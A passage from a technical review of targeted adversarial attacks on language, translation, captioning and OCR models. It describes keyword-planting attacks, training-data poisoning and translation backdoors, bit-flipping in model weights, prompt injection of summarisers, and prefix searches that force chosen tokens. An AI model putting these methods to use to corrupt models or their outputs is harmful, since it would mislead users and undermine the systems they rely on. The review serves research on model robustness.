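Placing one keyword was also easier than changing the word at every output position, although Cheng and colleagues rank the keyword goal as harder. On translations, the keyword attack always succeeded and changed an average of 1.8 words, while the non-overlapping attack changed 3.5 and still failed on about a tenth of the sentences. The keyword only has to be the model's top choice at one position, which the attacker can choose, but the non-overlapping attack fails if even one word, such as "in", stays in its original position. On Gigaword, even the two-keyword attack succeeded more often than the non-overlapping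 attack, though it changed more than twice as many words.

Cheng and colleagues also tried one keyword on a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, using subword tokens (pieces of words). They report a success rate 17% lower, or about 83% whether they mean per cent or percentage points, and an input BLEU 0.13 lower. They conclude that transformers are more robust, but they changed both the architecture and the tokens, so either could explain the difference.

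### Did the rest of the output survive?

Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of the original summary or translation remained after the attack. The BLEU scores in the table compare only inputs, and the sentiment and fluency checks also concern the input. The printed examples are the only evidence, and they vary a lot.

In one example with the keywords "police arrest", the attack changed the summary "yeltsin stays home after illness" to "yeltsin stays home after police arrest", which is fluent but false. The search produced this summary by replacing "nursing a" in the article with "cops cops", so the text now had the Russian president staying home with "cops cops respiratory infection".

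Another article reported that the Cambodian opposition had asked the Asian Development Bank to stop lending to the government. After six changes to the input, the model summarized it as "cambodia 's police arrest asian development bank". This summary still mentions the country and the bank but omits the opposition's request to stop the loans.

A third summary in the same list, "chinese police say they will continue crackdown on dissent", contains "police" but not "arrest", so it is a failure under the paper's rule, though it is one of the more believable false headlines.

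Cheng and colleagues observe that the attack tends to insert words that appeared alongside the keyword in the training data, such as "detectives" and "apprehended", rather than the keyword itself. One of the six changes to the Cambodian article is an exception, replacing "illegal" with "police".

The translation examples have the same weakness. For the keywords "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), the search turned a sentence about a toddler cooking with another person into "A dog is sit with another", followed by a placeholder for an unknown word. The German output has the same meaning, so the translator made no real mistake. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) tries to rule out such cases with a stricter definition of success. In another example, the altered English described two men "wearing dog Leon" and didn't mention sitting, yet the German described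 a dog sitting in the air. Here the model did add a word with no basis in the source, but the source was already nonsense.

### A search guided by a language model

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian translation models, which are transformers, from English into French and German. They used 1,000 sentences for each language, with an average length of about 27 words. Their objective combines the keyword's log probability at a single position with a measure of how far the new tokens are from the old ones:

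$$\min \ -\log p_k(K) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - \cos(v_i, v'_i)\right)$$

Here $K$ is the keyword, and $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th token before and after the change. At every step, the search again chooses $k$, the easiest position for the keyword. Each edit changes the translation, so the easiest position for "war" in the original translation may be a poor one three edits later.

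The embeddings in the second term come from GPT-2, a language model, rather than the translator. Sadrizadeh and colleagues argue that a language model's embeddings reflect similarity of meaning, while a translator's may not. They trained a linear layer to convert the translator's embeddings into ones that GPT-2 can use. The search takes gradient steps in the translator's embedding space, then uses the converted embeddings to find the nearest real token.

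Sadrizadeh and colleagues say that adding up the cosine distances keeps the number of changed tokens small, as the group lasso does. The argument is weaker for cosine distance than for the group lasso. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared distance, and Cheng and colleagues gave up a squared penalty because it spread the changes over too many words. The results include a similarity score for whole sentences but no count of changed words, so they don't show whether the number of changes stays small.

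The two attacks also differ in how they use projection. Seq2Sick, as printed, projects after every step. If a step moves an embedding only a tenth of the way to another word, projection puts it straight back, so a single step has to reach a new word. Sadrizadeh and colleagues keep the projected sentence only if the search hasn't visited it before. Otherwise they continue from the unprojected vectors, so small steps can add up until they reach a new word.

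They began with a heavy penalty on changes and relaxed it only when the attack failed. The table compares the two methods on the keyword "war" ("guerre" in French, "krieg" in German). The last two rows are averages over successful attacks only.

| Measure | French: new method | French: Seq2Sick | German: new method | German: Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99.29% | 86.68% | 83.84% | 27.41% |
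| Similarity of old and new input | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Relative fall in translation BLEU | 20% | 28% | 29% | 22% |

The new method was also faster, at 8.2 seconds for a sentence with "guerre" against 38.4 seconds for Seq2Sick.

The German result is striking because Seq2Sick had placed a random German keyword in all 500 of Cheng and colleagues' sentences, but placed "krieg" in barely a quarter of Sadrizadeh and colleagues' sentences. Longer sentences, a stronger translator and subword tokens probably all contributed, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Spelling may also have contributed, because German nouns take a capital letter and the paper prints "krieg" without one. If the target token was lower case, it would normally occur only inside longer words such as "Weltkrieg" (world war), which would make it harder for both methods to place. Sadrizadeh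 and colleagues also report results for more likely keywords, and their method had the higher success rate in every case.

The German similarity scores average only successful attacks, so they cover very different sets of sentences. Seq2Sick's 0.74 comes from the 27% of attacks that worked, presumably the easier ones. The gap in similarity might well be wider on equally hard sentences.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues treat a larger fall in BLEU as better, so the BLEU row favours Seq2Sick in French, but the same result is worse for an attacker who wants a believable translation with one planted word. BLEU also can't separate damage from other changes, because it falls when the planted word displaces a correct one, when the model correctly translates an edited source word, and when the rest of the sentence becomes garbled.

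One printed example suggests that an attack can do very little damage. In the source sentence, a politician wanted a guarantee that no money from a rescue package would go on extra bureaucracy. The keyword was "programme", which the model already rated as its second choice at one position. The search replaced "bureaucracy" with "workforc", apparently a fragment of "workforce". In the French, "plan de sauvetage" (rescue plan) became "programme de sauvetage", the edited word became "main-d'œuvre" (workforce), and nearly everything else stayed the same. The search hadn't edited "rescue package", so the model wasn't just translating the edit when it produced the keyword. But "programme de sauvetage" is also a reasonable translation of "rescue package", so the keyword did no harm. On the same sentence, Seq2Sick changed "package" itself to "Programs".

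### Are sequence models inherently more robust?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, for two reasons. First, an attacker can't make invisible changes to text, since a reader can notice even one altered word. Second, a sequence model has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, so forcing it to produce a particular sentence is hard.

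The phrase "cops cops respiratory infection" is enough to show that readers can notice the attack's changes to a text. Such changes would be equally visible in an attack on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Cheng and colleagues did not run their attack on a text classifier, which would have been the natural way to test whether sequence output adds any protection of its own.

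In other experiments, the output was still a sequence but the attacker could change a continuous input, and the protection largely disappeared. Show-and-Fool had already produced whole target captions 95.8% of the time. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports 100% success at making a speech recognition system transcribe any chosen phrase. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, achieved the same rate on a sequence-to-sequence model. They gave each of 1,000 recordings a different sentence of similar length as its target, and the model transcribed the exact target every time. The same model transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without an error.

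Listeners hardly noticed the alterations. When asked whether a single recording contained any noise, they said yes for 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the clean ones. However, none of these attacks worked under simulated room echo. Versions built to withstand echo succeeded between 50% and 65% of the time but were much easier to hear.

The closest comparison with Cheng and colleagues' translator is direct speech translation. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to recordings to make such systems produce one of five insulting sentences, such as "Shame on you". They counted an output as a success if its meaning was close enough. When the large version of Seamless, a multilingual model, translated into English, the attack worked on 59 of 60 recordings with the most noise, 52 with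 a medium amount and 32 with the least. Liu and colleagues' description of the noise as imperceptible seems overstated, because the recordings scored only 1.1, 1.4 and 2.4, respectively, on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5.

Newer image-reading models are also vulnerable. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates approaching 100% for chosen captions on undefended LLaVA, an openly available model. Models that convert the picture into discrete tokens don't seem to be safer, because the attack depends on whether the attacker's own input is discrete. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes effective attacks on such models. The attacker still controls the pixels and can adjust them until the tokens change.

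Even with text inputs, an attacker can make a model produce a whole chosen sentence if the input doesn't have to stay close to an existing one. He and Glass (2019), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, searched for inputs that would make dialogue models give malicious replies. For many of these replies, they found inputs that led the models to assign the reply a large probability.

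Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured the difference between attacking discrete and continuous inputs. The main comparison used a language model with 70 million parameters, random input text and random target tokens. Fort replaced the opening tokens of the input one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. Forcing one chosen token as the next output half the time took about 12 replaced tokens, and forcing four in a row took about 33. When Fort could instead change the embeddings freely, changing the embedding of a single input token was enough to control about 24 output tokens.

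The apparent advantage of attacking continuous inputs reflects how much more information a vector holds than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds about 16 bits, whereas a vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each holds 8,192. Per bit under the attacker's control, the text attack was more efficient, though the two were within about a factor of two of each other. On this evidence, discreteness itself doesn't protect a model. Text is harder to attack because each token carries so few bits, and an attacker who can change more tokens gets more control. Fort tested text replacement on only one small model, so the exact ratio may not hold for others.

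Fort's results support part of Cheng and colleagues' reasoning, since the size of the output an attacker wants to control clearly matters. But a keyword attack leaves most of the output free to vary, so the argument from output size has little bearing on Cheng and colleagues' keyword attack, which placed a single keyword at least 99.6% of the time on the LSTMs and about 83% of the time on the transformer. The argument applies to dictating a sentence, which they did not test on text.

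A low success rate can also result from a weak search. On the same German translation model with one keyword, Seq2Sick succeeded 27.41% of the time and the next method 83.84%, so the first figure alone would have made the model look robust. In these experiments, text input made attacks more visible and more laborious, but the evidence that sequence models are inherently robust is weak.

### Large language models

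Very little published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to test keyword attacks on translation or summarisation by large language models. The white-box results for text come from LSTMs and from translation models that are small by today's standards, and nobody knows how well they apply to large language models.

Researchers still use the two attacks as baselines. *Vision-fused Attack* (2024) reran both on Chinese-English and Japanese-English translation, but it used Seq2Sick for the non-overlapping goal and again targeted dedicated translation models.

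The most similar recent work is *TFL* (2026), which makes language models such as Qwen3-8B give answers containing a chosen keyword. It flips individual bits in the model's stored weights and leaves the input unchanged, so the attacker needs a way to tamper with the machine's memory. Its results therefore don't show how many words of an article an attacker would have to change.

One likely reason for the gap is that attackers of large language models have an easier option. These models follow instructions, so someone who controls part of a document can write an instruction into it, a method called prompt injection. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses summarisation as an example of a task an attacker can hijack this way. One goal it lists is to make the model produce fixed content chosen by the attacker and then continue with material relevant to the user's request.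 This is close to a keyword attack that leaves the rest of the output intact, but the attacker adds new text openly, without trying to keep the input almost the same.

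## Experiments that replace one word and measure the rest of the output

Ebrahimi and colleagues used attacks that remove or replace one word of a translation, and judged success by how well the attack preserved the other words. Sadrizadeh and colleagues, by contrast, treated a bigger change to the translation as a better attack. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of the translation around the planted keyword stayed the same.

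Ebrahimi and colleagues trained three models to translate French, German and Czech into English, each on 122,000 to 235,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. The models take characters as input and output words. The attacker can change, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighbouring ones. The experiment excluded any edit that produced another word in the model's vocabulary, because the model should then translate the new word. For example, changing the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked) should put "nude" in the English translation.

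### Estimating the effect of one edit

Running the model on every possible edit would be slow, so the attack estimates their effects from the gradient. The model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Changing $a$ to $b$ lowers the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss $J$ is therefore

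$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are those two entries. One gradient calculation gives the slopes for every character at every position. For a 60-character sentence and an alphabet of 100 characters, that is enough to rank all 5,940 single-character changes. The method treats the other edits as several changes at once. Inserting a letter near the start of a word, for example, moves all the later letters along by one.

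The estimate is rough because it assumes that the slope stays the same from one character to another. On German test sentences, the rank correlation between the estimated and true changes in loss was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the sentences. The estimate is therefore a decent guide to which edits to try, but the attack still has to run the model to measure an edit's effect.

The three goals differ in what the search tries to achieve and in how it makes its edits.

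| Goal | Aim of the search | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the whole translation less likely | One in every word, all at once |
| Muting | Make one chosen word less likely | One at a time, by greedy search |
| Replacement | Make a new word more likely in place of the old one | One at a time, by beam search |

Greedy search makes the edit with the best estimated effect, recalculates the gradient for the edited sentence and repeats. Beam search keeps the five most promising versions of the sentence at each step, ranked by the loss measured so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit. Beam search takes about five times as much computation, and Ebrahimi and colleagues used it only for replacement, which they considered the hardest goal. Both searches could edit up to 20% of the characters.

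None of the three losses rewards keeping the other words the same. They mostly stay the same because the edits are local. In all five muting and replacement examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues print, the attack misspelled only the source word corresponding to the target word, although it was given no information about which source word that was. Other words can still change. In a sentence about a violin maker and psychotherapist, the attack misspelled only "Psychotherapeut", which turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the translation. It also changed "wizard maker", the model's original mistranslation of "violin maker", to "brick maker".

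### Comparing the result with a perfect one-word change

Even a perfect one-word replacement lowers BLEU, by an amount that depends on the word's position. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, and a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to more of these than a word at the end. In a ten-word sentence with no repeated words, replacing the fifth word lowers the score from 1 to 0.66, while replacing the last word lowers it only to 0.88.

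Ebrahimi and colleagues correct for this by dividing one BLEU score by another:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)}$$

Here $T$ is the translation before the attack, $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the translation after it, and $T_p$ is the perfect result, which differs from $T$ only in the chosen word. For muting, $T_p$ has a placeholder in place of that word. An attack succeeds if the ratio is at least $\alpha$, a threshold between 0 and 1. The success rate is the share of all test sentences for which the attack succeeds.

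In one of their replacement attacks, for example, the model had translated a German sentence as "A war is no longer a competition between states, like it used to be", and the attack aimed to replace "competition" with "throwaway". Changing only that word would score 0.82 against the original translation. The actual output replaced "competition" with "throwaway planet" and "like" with "as", which scores 0.57. The ratio is 0.57 / 0.82, or 0.70.

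In another example, the attack changed only the last word of the translation, from "feminist" to "ruin", producing "In the last few years, they've evolved to a safe ruin". The ratio is 1.00 because the attack preserved the rest of the model's translation, including its mistakes. In the German sentence, a woman had become a visible feminist, so "they've" and "safe" were wrong before the attack.

The lowest of the three ratios, 0.52, comes from a muting attack on the word "damn". The German speaker says that feminists are still fighting for so much, want so much and need "so damn much". The model's original translation ended in "so damn, so damn, so damn". After the attack, the translation no longer contained the swear word and included "we still fight for so much", which is closer to the German. The rest of the sentence changed a lot but did not clearly get worse.

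At $\alpha = 0.5$, all three attacks succeed. At 0.6 the muting attack fails, and at 0.8 only the "ruin" attack succeeds. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore plot the success rate against $\alpha$ instead of giving one number.

The ratio in the printed formula doesn't depend on whether the attack reached its goal. If the attack on "competition" had left the translation unchanged, the ratio would have been 1 / 0.82, or 1.22, which passes any threshold. If the model had written "banana" instead of "throwaway" and kept everything else, the ratio would have been exactly 1, because the original translation contains neither word. Ebrahimi and colleagues presumably checked separately that the old word was gone and the new one had appeared, but anyone who reuses the formula needs to add that check.

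### Random edits against gradient-guided ones

In untargeted attacks, guidance made little difference to insertions. On German and Czech, random swaps lowered BLEU slightly more than guided swaps did. Guidance clearly helped only when the attack replaced one character with another. Those replacements lowered French BLEU to 4.27 with guidance and 6.98 without it.

The two kinds of attacker differed much more at muting. The table gives the average number of character edits in attacks that removed the chosen word, regardless of changes to the rest of the translation. It also gives the number of queries to the model, including those made in failed attacks, apparently totaled over each test set of about 1,100 sentences.

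| Source language | Edits, guided | Edits, random | Queries, guided | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

Random edits probably removed mainly the easier words, so the difference in the number of edits might be larger if both methods were compared on the same words. Gradient guidance didn't save time, because calculating and sorting the gradients took about as long as the extra queries.

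The guided attack also had a clearly higher success rate under the BLEU-ratio test, for both muting and replacement. Replacement was much harder than muting for both attackers, even though the new word in this test was the model's second choice. Success fell steeply for less likely words.

These results support Ebrahimi and colleagues' case for goal-based tests. A random typo in every word already ruins the translator's output, so a cleverer attacker can do little more damage. But removing one particular word from the translation depends on finding the right place to edit, and the gradient helps considerably with that.

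The argument is reasonable, but the experiment varied both the attack's goal and the number of edits, so some of the contrast may come from the number of edits. The untargeted attacks edited every word in the sentence, while a successful guided muting attack needed to change only about two characters. If the untargeted attacks had also been limited to two characters, guidance might have made a clear difference there too.

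### Changing chosen words in a scanned document

An attacker can also make the unchanged words part of the target. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, did this with Tesseract, a widely used open-source program that converts pictures of text into text. They had full access to the software, including its weights. For each line they wanted to alter, they wrote a complete target text that matched the printed line except for the chosen words. They then searched for faint noise to add to the picture of that line, using a loss that rose if any character in the output differed from the target. They did not change the pictures of the other lines.

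Tesseract's network is also a more convenient target than a translator. It estimates the characters in each narrow slice of the picture without using the characters it has already produced, so a forced word doesn't change the rest of the line the way it can in a translation. The slices aren't fully independent, though, because the network carries information along the line. Song and Shmatikov warn that noise that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally".

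The first test used 120 pairs of opposites with similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence", in 16 fonts. Tesseract read the printed word as its opposite 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the font, and the rate was over 90% for most fonts.

They then attacked whole documents from Hillary Clinton's published emails. One email welcomed President Obama's decision to send more US forces to Afghanistan and predicted that allies would also send more. After the attack, Tesseract's output contained "decrease" and "decreases" instead of "increase" and "increases" where the email described the US forces. The rest of the text stayed the same, so the US appeared to be withdrawing troops while its allies added them. In another email, the attack moved a dinner from Tuesday, May 19 to Thursday, May 21 and changed the sender's name from Terry to Jerry. Words from the list of opposites occur in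 2,207 of the 7,945 emails, so an attacker would often find something to change.

Besides the individual email examples, Song and Shmatikov ran larger tests in which they fed Tesseract's output to another program. For 250 short film reviews, Tesseract produced the target text with 92% accuracy, and a classifier that had judged all the original reviews correctly got only 5% right from Tesseract's output. The target texts didn't have to make sense to a person, and one changed "the best of the Swashbucklers" to "too mess too the Swashbucklers".

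The attack works poorly on paper. Noise strong enough to survive printing usually made Tesseract reject the image, although Song and Shmatikov got one altered word through a printer and scanner. They also list transfer to other systems as a limitation.

### Removing an object from a caption

Noise added to a photograph can affect any word of its caption, so an attack can't keep the rest of the caption unchanged just by making local edits. In Show-and-Fool's cake example, none of the original description remained. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes changing exactly one word of a caption as harder than attacking a classifier. As a proof of concept, it recolours photographs until the second word of a captioning model's output changes to "dog" and the other words stay the same.

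*Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (2020) uses a loss with three parts. One penalises the words to be removed, another penalises errors about the remaining content of the picture, and the third limits the noise. On two captioners, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words and kept accuracy on the rest at 97.3% and 97.4%.

Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*, attacked CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Their attack alters a photograph to lower its match with the name of the object to hide and raise its match with the names of the other objects. They tested what happens without the second part, which protects the other objects. They chose 50 photographs with two main objects each, passed the altered versions to a captioner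 that uses CLIP's image encoder, and counted how often the caption omitted the hidden object and how often it kept the other one.

| What the loss rewarded | Hidden object omitted | Other object kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one object | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| Keeping the other object | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| Both | 94% | 100% | 94% |

The first and last rows differ little in the first column, but the attack that didn't account for the other object removed it from the captions of 11 of the 50 photographs. More surprisingly, the middle row shows that strengthening one object was enough to remove the other from three-quarters of the captions, perhaps because a short caption leaves out whatever is less prominent to the model. With only 50 photographs, the difference between 90% and 94% in the first column is two photographs.

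Keeping the other object is also a weaker condition than keeping the rest of the caption. Daw and colleagues note that they did not count bad grammar or invented objects as failures, and that this version of the attack often produced ungrammatical captions. A second version targeted a full caption that left out the object. Its captions were closer in meaning to the ideal result, with a similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.69 for the first version, but it met both conditions slightly less often, in 90% of the photographs.

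### Asking an unrelated question about the same picture

A caption mentions only a few things in a picture, so it may not show damage to the model's reading of everything else. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) checked for such damage in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* by asking each model two questions about the same altered picture. The attack was meant to make the model answer the first question falsely, for example by giving "blue" as the colour of someone's coat. The second question was about a different part of the picture, such as where the person was, and the model was supposed to keep answering it correctly. They kept only the 1,065 cases in which every model had answered both questions correctly before the attack, so accuracy on the unrelated question started at 100%.

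Their method attacks a component that condenses a picture into 32 vectors, each of which tends to capture a different aspect of it. At every step, the attack finds the three vectors most closely related to the false answer and moves the picture towards that answer. It also penalises any change in the other 29 vectors from their values for the clean picture. The table compares this method with Chain-of-Attack, an earlier method without this penalty. Neither method changed any colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255.

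| Model | Chain-of-Attack: false answer | Chain-of-Attack: unrelated answer correct | New method: false answer | New method: unrelated answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7% | 60.9% | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8% | 70.1% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7% | 65.8% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% | 64.6% | 65.5% | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6% | 74.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

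The new method preserved more correct answers to unrelated questions than Chain-of-Attack on all five models, and also planted the false answer more often. The penalty accounts for only part of this preservation. Under attack, BLIP-2 answered 85.2% of the unrelated questions correctly with the penalty and 80.6% without it.

Even with the penalty, between 14% and 26% of the unrelated answers became wrong. The true damage may be greater, because some unrelated questions are yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by luck. Cao and colleagues report the two rates separately, so the table doesn't show how often an attack did both things on the same picture. For BLIP-2 the figure is between 68% and 83%, and for MiniGPT-4 it could be as low as 41%.

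Cao and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but for these five models they crafted the noise with the image encoder that each model uses. On GPT-4, the attack planted its false answer only 17% of the time, so it is unsurprising that accuracy on the unrelated questions stayed at 93%.

### Changing the model instead of the input

All these attackers have to alter each sentence or picture that they want the model to misread. An attacker who changes the model itself can affect everyone who uses it without altering their inputs. Attackers usually do this by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model a chosen mistake. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained German-English translators on data in which the German for "help refugees" was sometimes translated as "stop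 refugees". The attacker needs no access to the model or its training set, only a way to get false translations onto web pages that developers collect. When the researchers planted sentence pairs in copies of news pages, a standard collection tool accepted 35% of the false pairs and 42% of the correct ones. With 32 false pairs among 200,000, the attack succeeded at least 65% of the time. Common phrases were harder to attack because the model also sees many correct translations of them.

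In a poisoning attack, preservation means that the model still translates other sentences normally, including those that contain "help" or "refugees" separately, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the other words of the same translation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, poisoned only English text, which developers often translate back into German by machine to get more training pairs. If the machine drops the insult from a sentence about "reprobate Albert Einstein", the resulting pair trains the translator to add the insult to a plain mention of Einstein. Across eight attacks with 1,024 planted sentences each, success ranged from 2.6% for "flat" before "earth" to 92.9% for "madman" before "Van Gogh". The BLEU score on ordinary text stayed between 22.7 and 23.7, and was about the same for the most successful attacks as for the one that failed.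 An attacker can also corrupt one language pair by poisoning another. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) describes poisoning Malay-Javanese data to corrupt translation from Indonesian into English, since developers are less likely to notice errors in a language pair they know little about.

The bit-flipping attack in *TFL* requires much more access, because the attacker needs the model's weights and must run a program on the same machine. The loss counts only the positions where a keyword should appear, so it does not penalise damage to other answers. To limit that damage, *TFL* adds a protective score, which ranks the 100 most promising bits by how much each helps the keyword and how much it harms performance on an unrelated benchmark. In the main tests, 3 to 14 flips were enough to make three language models give false answers to two questions, about the first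 US president and the highest mountain. Afterwards, one version of Qwen3-8B scored 85% on maths problems and 52% on trivia, but the main results don't include scores from before the attack. The protective score mattered most when the search could change any layer. On a DeepSeek model, trivia accuracy was 51% with it and 3% without it, and without it the attack also failed to plant the false answers. When the search covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, maths accuracy fell to zero even with the protective score, whereas an attack confined to the last layer left it at 65%.

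## How a word's likelihood affects whether it can be forced

Seq2Sick placed nearly every randomly chosen keyword when it had only one to place, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had far less success with unlikely words than with likely ones. So it isn't clear whether an attacker can force any given word, or how much it helps if the word is already likely. Some researchers have turned to control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states a system can reach when someone chooses its inputs.

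### The reachable set

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, consider a language model that has to continue a fixed text $x_0$. The attacker can't change the text but can put up to $k$ tokens, $u$, in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens can produce:

$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k, \text{ the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}$$

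The output must come immediately after the text, and the model uses greedy decoding. When $k = 0$, only one continuation of a given length is possible. Increasing $k$ can add possible continuations but cannot remove any.

Nobody can list the whole set, because a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ prefixes of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a measure that researchers can estimate from a sample of texts and target outputs. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that sample if

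$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\} \le \epsilon$$

For example, if prefixes of at most ten tokens can produce 97 of 100 targets, the model is controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$. The value of $\epsilon$ depends on the targets as well as the model, so a sample of easy targets gives a small $\epsilon$.

### A limit on what attention can do

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a theorem about self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. At each position, an attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, one from each token. Part of this average comes from the fixed text and part from the attacker's tokens. To reach a target vector, the attacker's part must cancel whatever in the text's part points away from the target. Each attacker token can cancel only a limited amount, which depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum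 length of the token's vector. If the part to be canceled is larger than $k$ times that amount, no prefix of $k$ tokens can reach the target.

Suppose the unwanted part has length 3 and each added token can cancel at most 0.5. Five tokens can cancel at most 2.5, so the target is out of reach. With six tokens, the theorem no longer rules the target out, but it doesn't show that six are enough. The added tokens might introduce an unwanted part of their own, or cancelling the full 0.5 might require a vector that no real token has. The theorem therefore gives only a necessary condition for reaching a target.

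According to the formula, text whose tokens already attend strongly to one another is harder to overrule. (The paper's appendix draws the opposite conclusion, apparently by mistake.)

The theorem also doesn't directly show which words an attacker can force. It covers a single attention layer, while a language model has many layers with other operations between them. It also concerns one exact output vector, but a word appears whenever its logit is the highest, which is true for a whole region of vectors, so an attacker who can't reach one of them may still reach another.

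Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove nearly the opposite for complete transformers. For almost all settings of the weights, every possible set of output vectors has some input that produces it. Modern transformers normalise the input to each layer, which caps what the layer can contribute, and then add the original input back, so an attacker who can choose the input vectors freely can always compensate for the capped contribution. The result doesn't hold for attention on its own, which fits the theorem of Bhargava and colleagues.

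Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2's final layer decode to a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was trained. But they caution that their theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary prompts, because a user can only enter real tokens and the model then generates its answer one token at a time. The simplest attacks on summarisers failed because of the same gap between unconstrained vectors and real words.

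### Words that no input can force

A few tokens are impossible to force under greedy decoding because no internal state of the model gives them the highest logit. The model's last layer computes each token's logit by multiplying the internal state by that token's weights. Suppose the state is a single number $x$ and three tokens have weights of −1, 0.2 and 1. If $x$ is 3, the logits are −3, 0.6 and 3. If $x$ is −3, they are 3, −0.6 and −3. The token with weight 0.2 never has the highest logit. In a real model the state has hundreds of dimensions, but this can still happen to a token whose weights lie in the middle of the other tokens' weights.

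Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 language and translation models for such tokens and found them in 13, all Marian translators from the Helsinki collection. Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian models that translate from English into French and German. Grivas and colleagues didn't test those two models because they chose only Helsinki models that translate between languages with different scripts.

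The impossible tokens were mostly single characters and text fragments. Only two were word stems, and the translation models could spell the words containing them in other ways. Grivas and colleagues left open whether beam search might still produce some of these tokens.

So for practically every word, some internal state would make the model produce it. An attacker still has to find an input that leads to that state, which Grivas and colleagues suspect may be very hard for some tokens.

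### Measurements on Falcon and Llama models

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested three language models. They searched for short prefixes that, when placed before a fixed Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, would force a chosen next token. For prefixes of up to three tokens, they tried every vocabulary token at one position at a time. For longer prefixes, they used gradients to pick promising replacements. The table shows how often a prefix of at most ten tokens worked.

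| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the passage | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from all ranks | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The high success rates for the true next token are the least surprising, because the models were trained to predict such tokens. Each extra token in the prefix cut the failure rate by a roughly constant factor.

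Prefixes of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the model's first choice. Among the evenly drawn tokens that the search forced, a token's rank was almost unrelated to the length of the prefix. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that reachability depends on far more than prior likelihood.

That seems right for individual tokens, but the comparison of prefix lengths leaves out the targets that the search never forced, which were more than half of the total. If unlikely tokens failed more often, the comparison would not show it. The success rates suggest that they did, since Falcon-7b's rate was 89% for its 75 most likely tokens but 46% for the even sample. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so hardly any token in that sample would have been among the top 75. The tokens that the models rated as most likely also never needed a long prefix.

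All these rates are lower bounds, because failing to find a prefix that works doesn't prove that none exists. The search ran for only 34 rounds per attempt at the longer lengths, and a better search might well force many of the remaining 54%.

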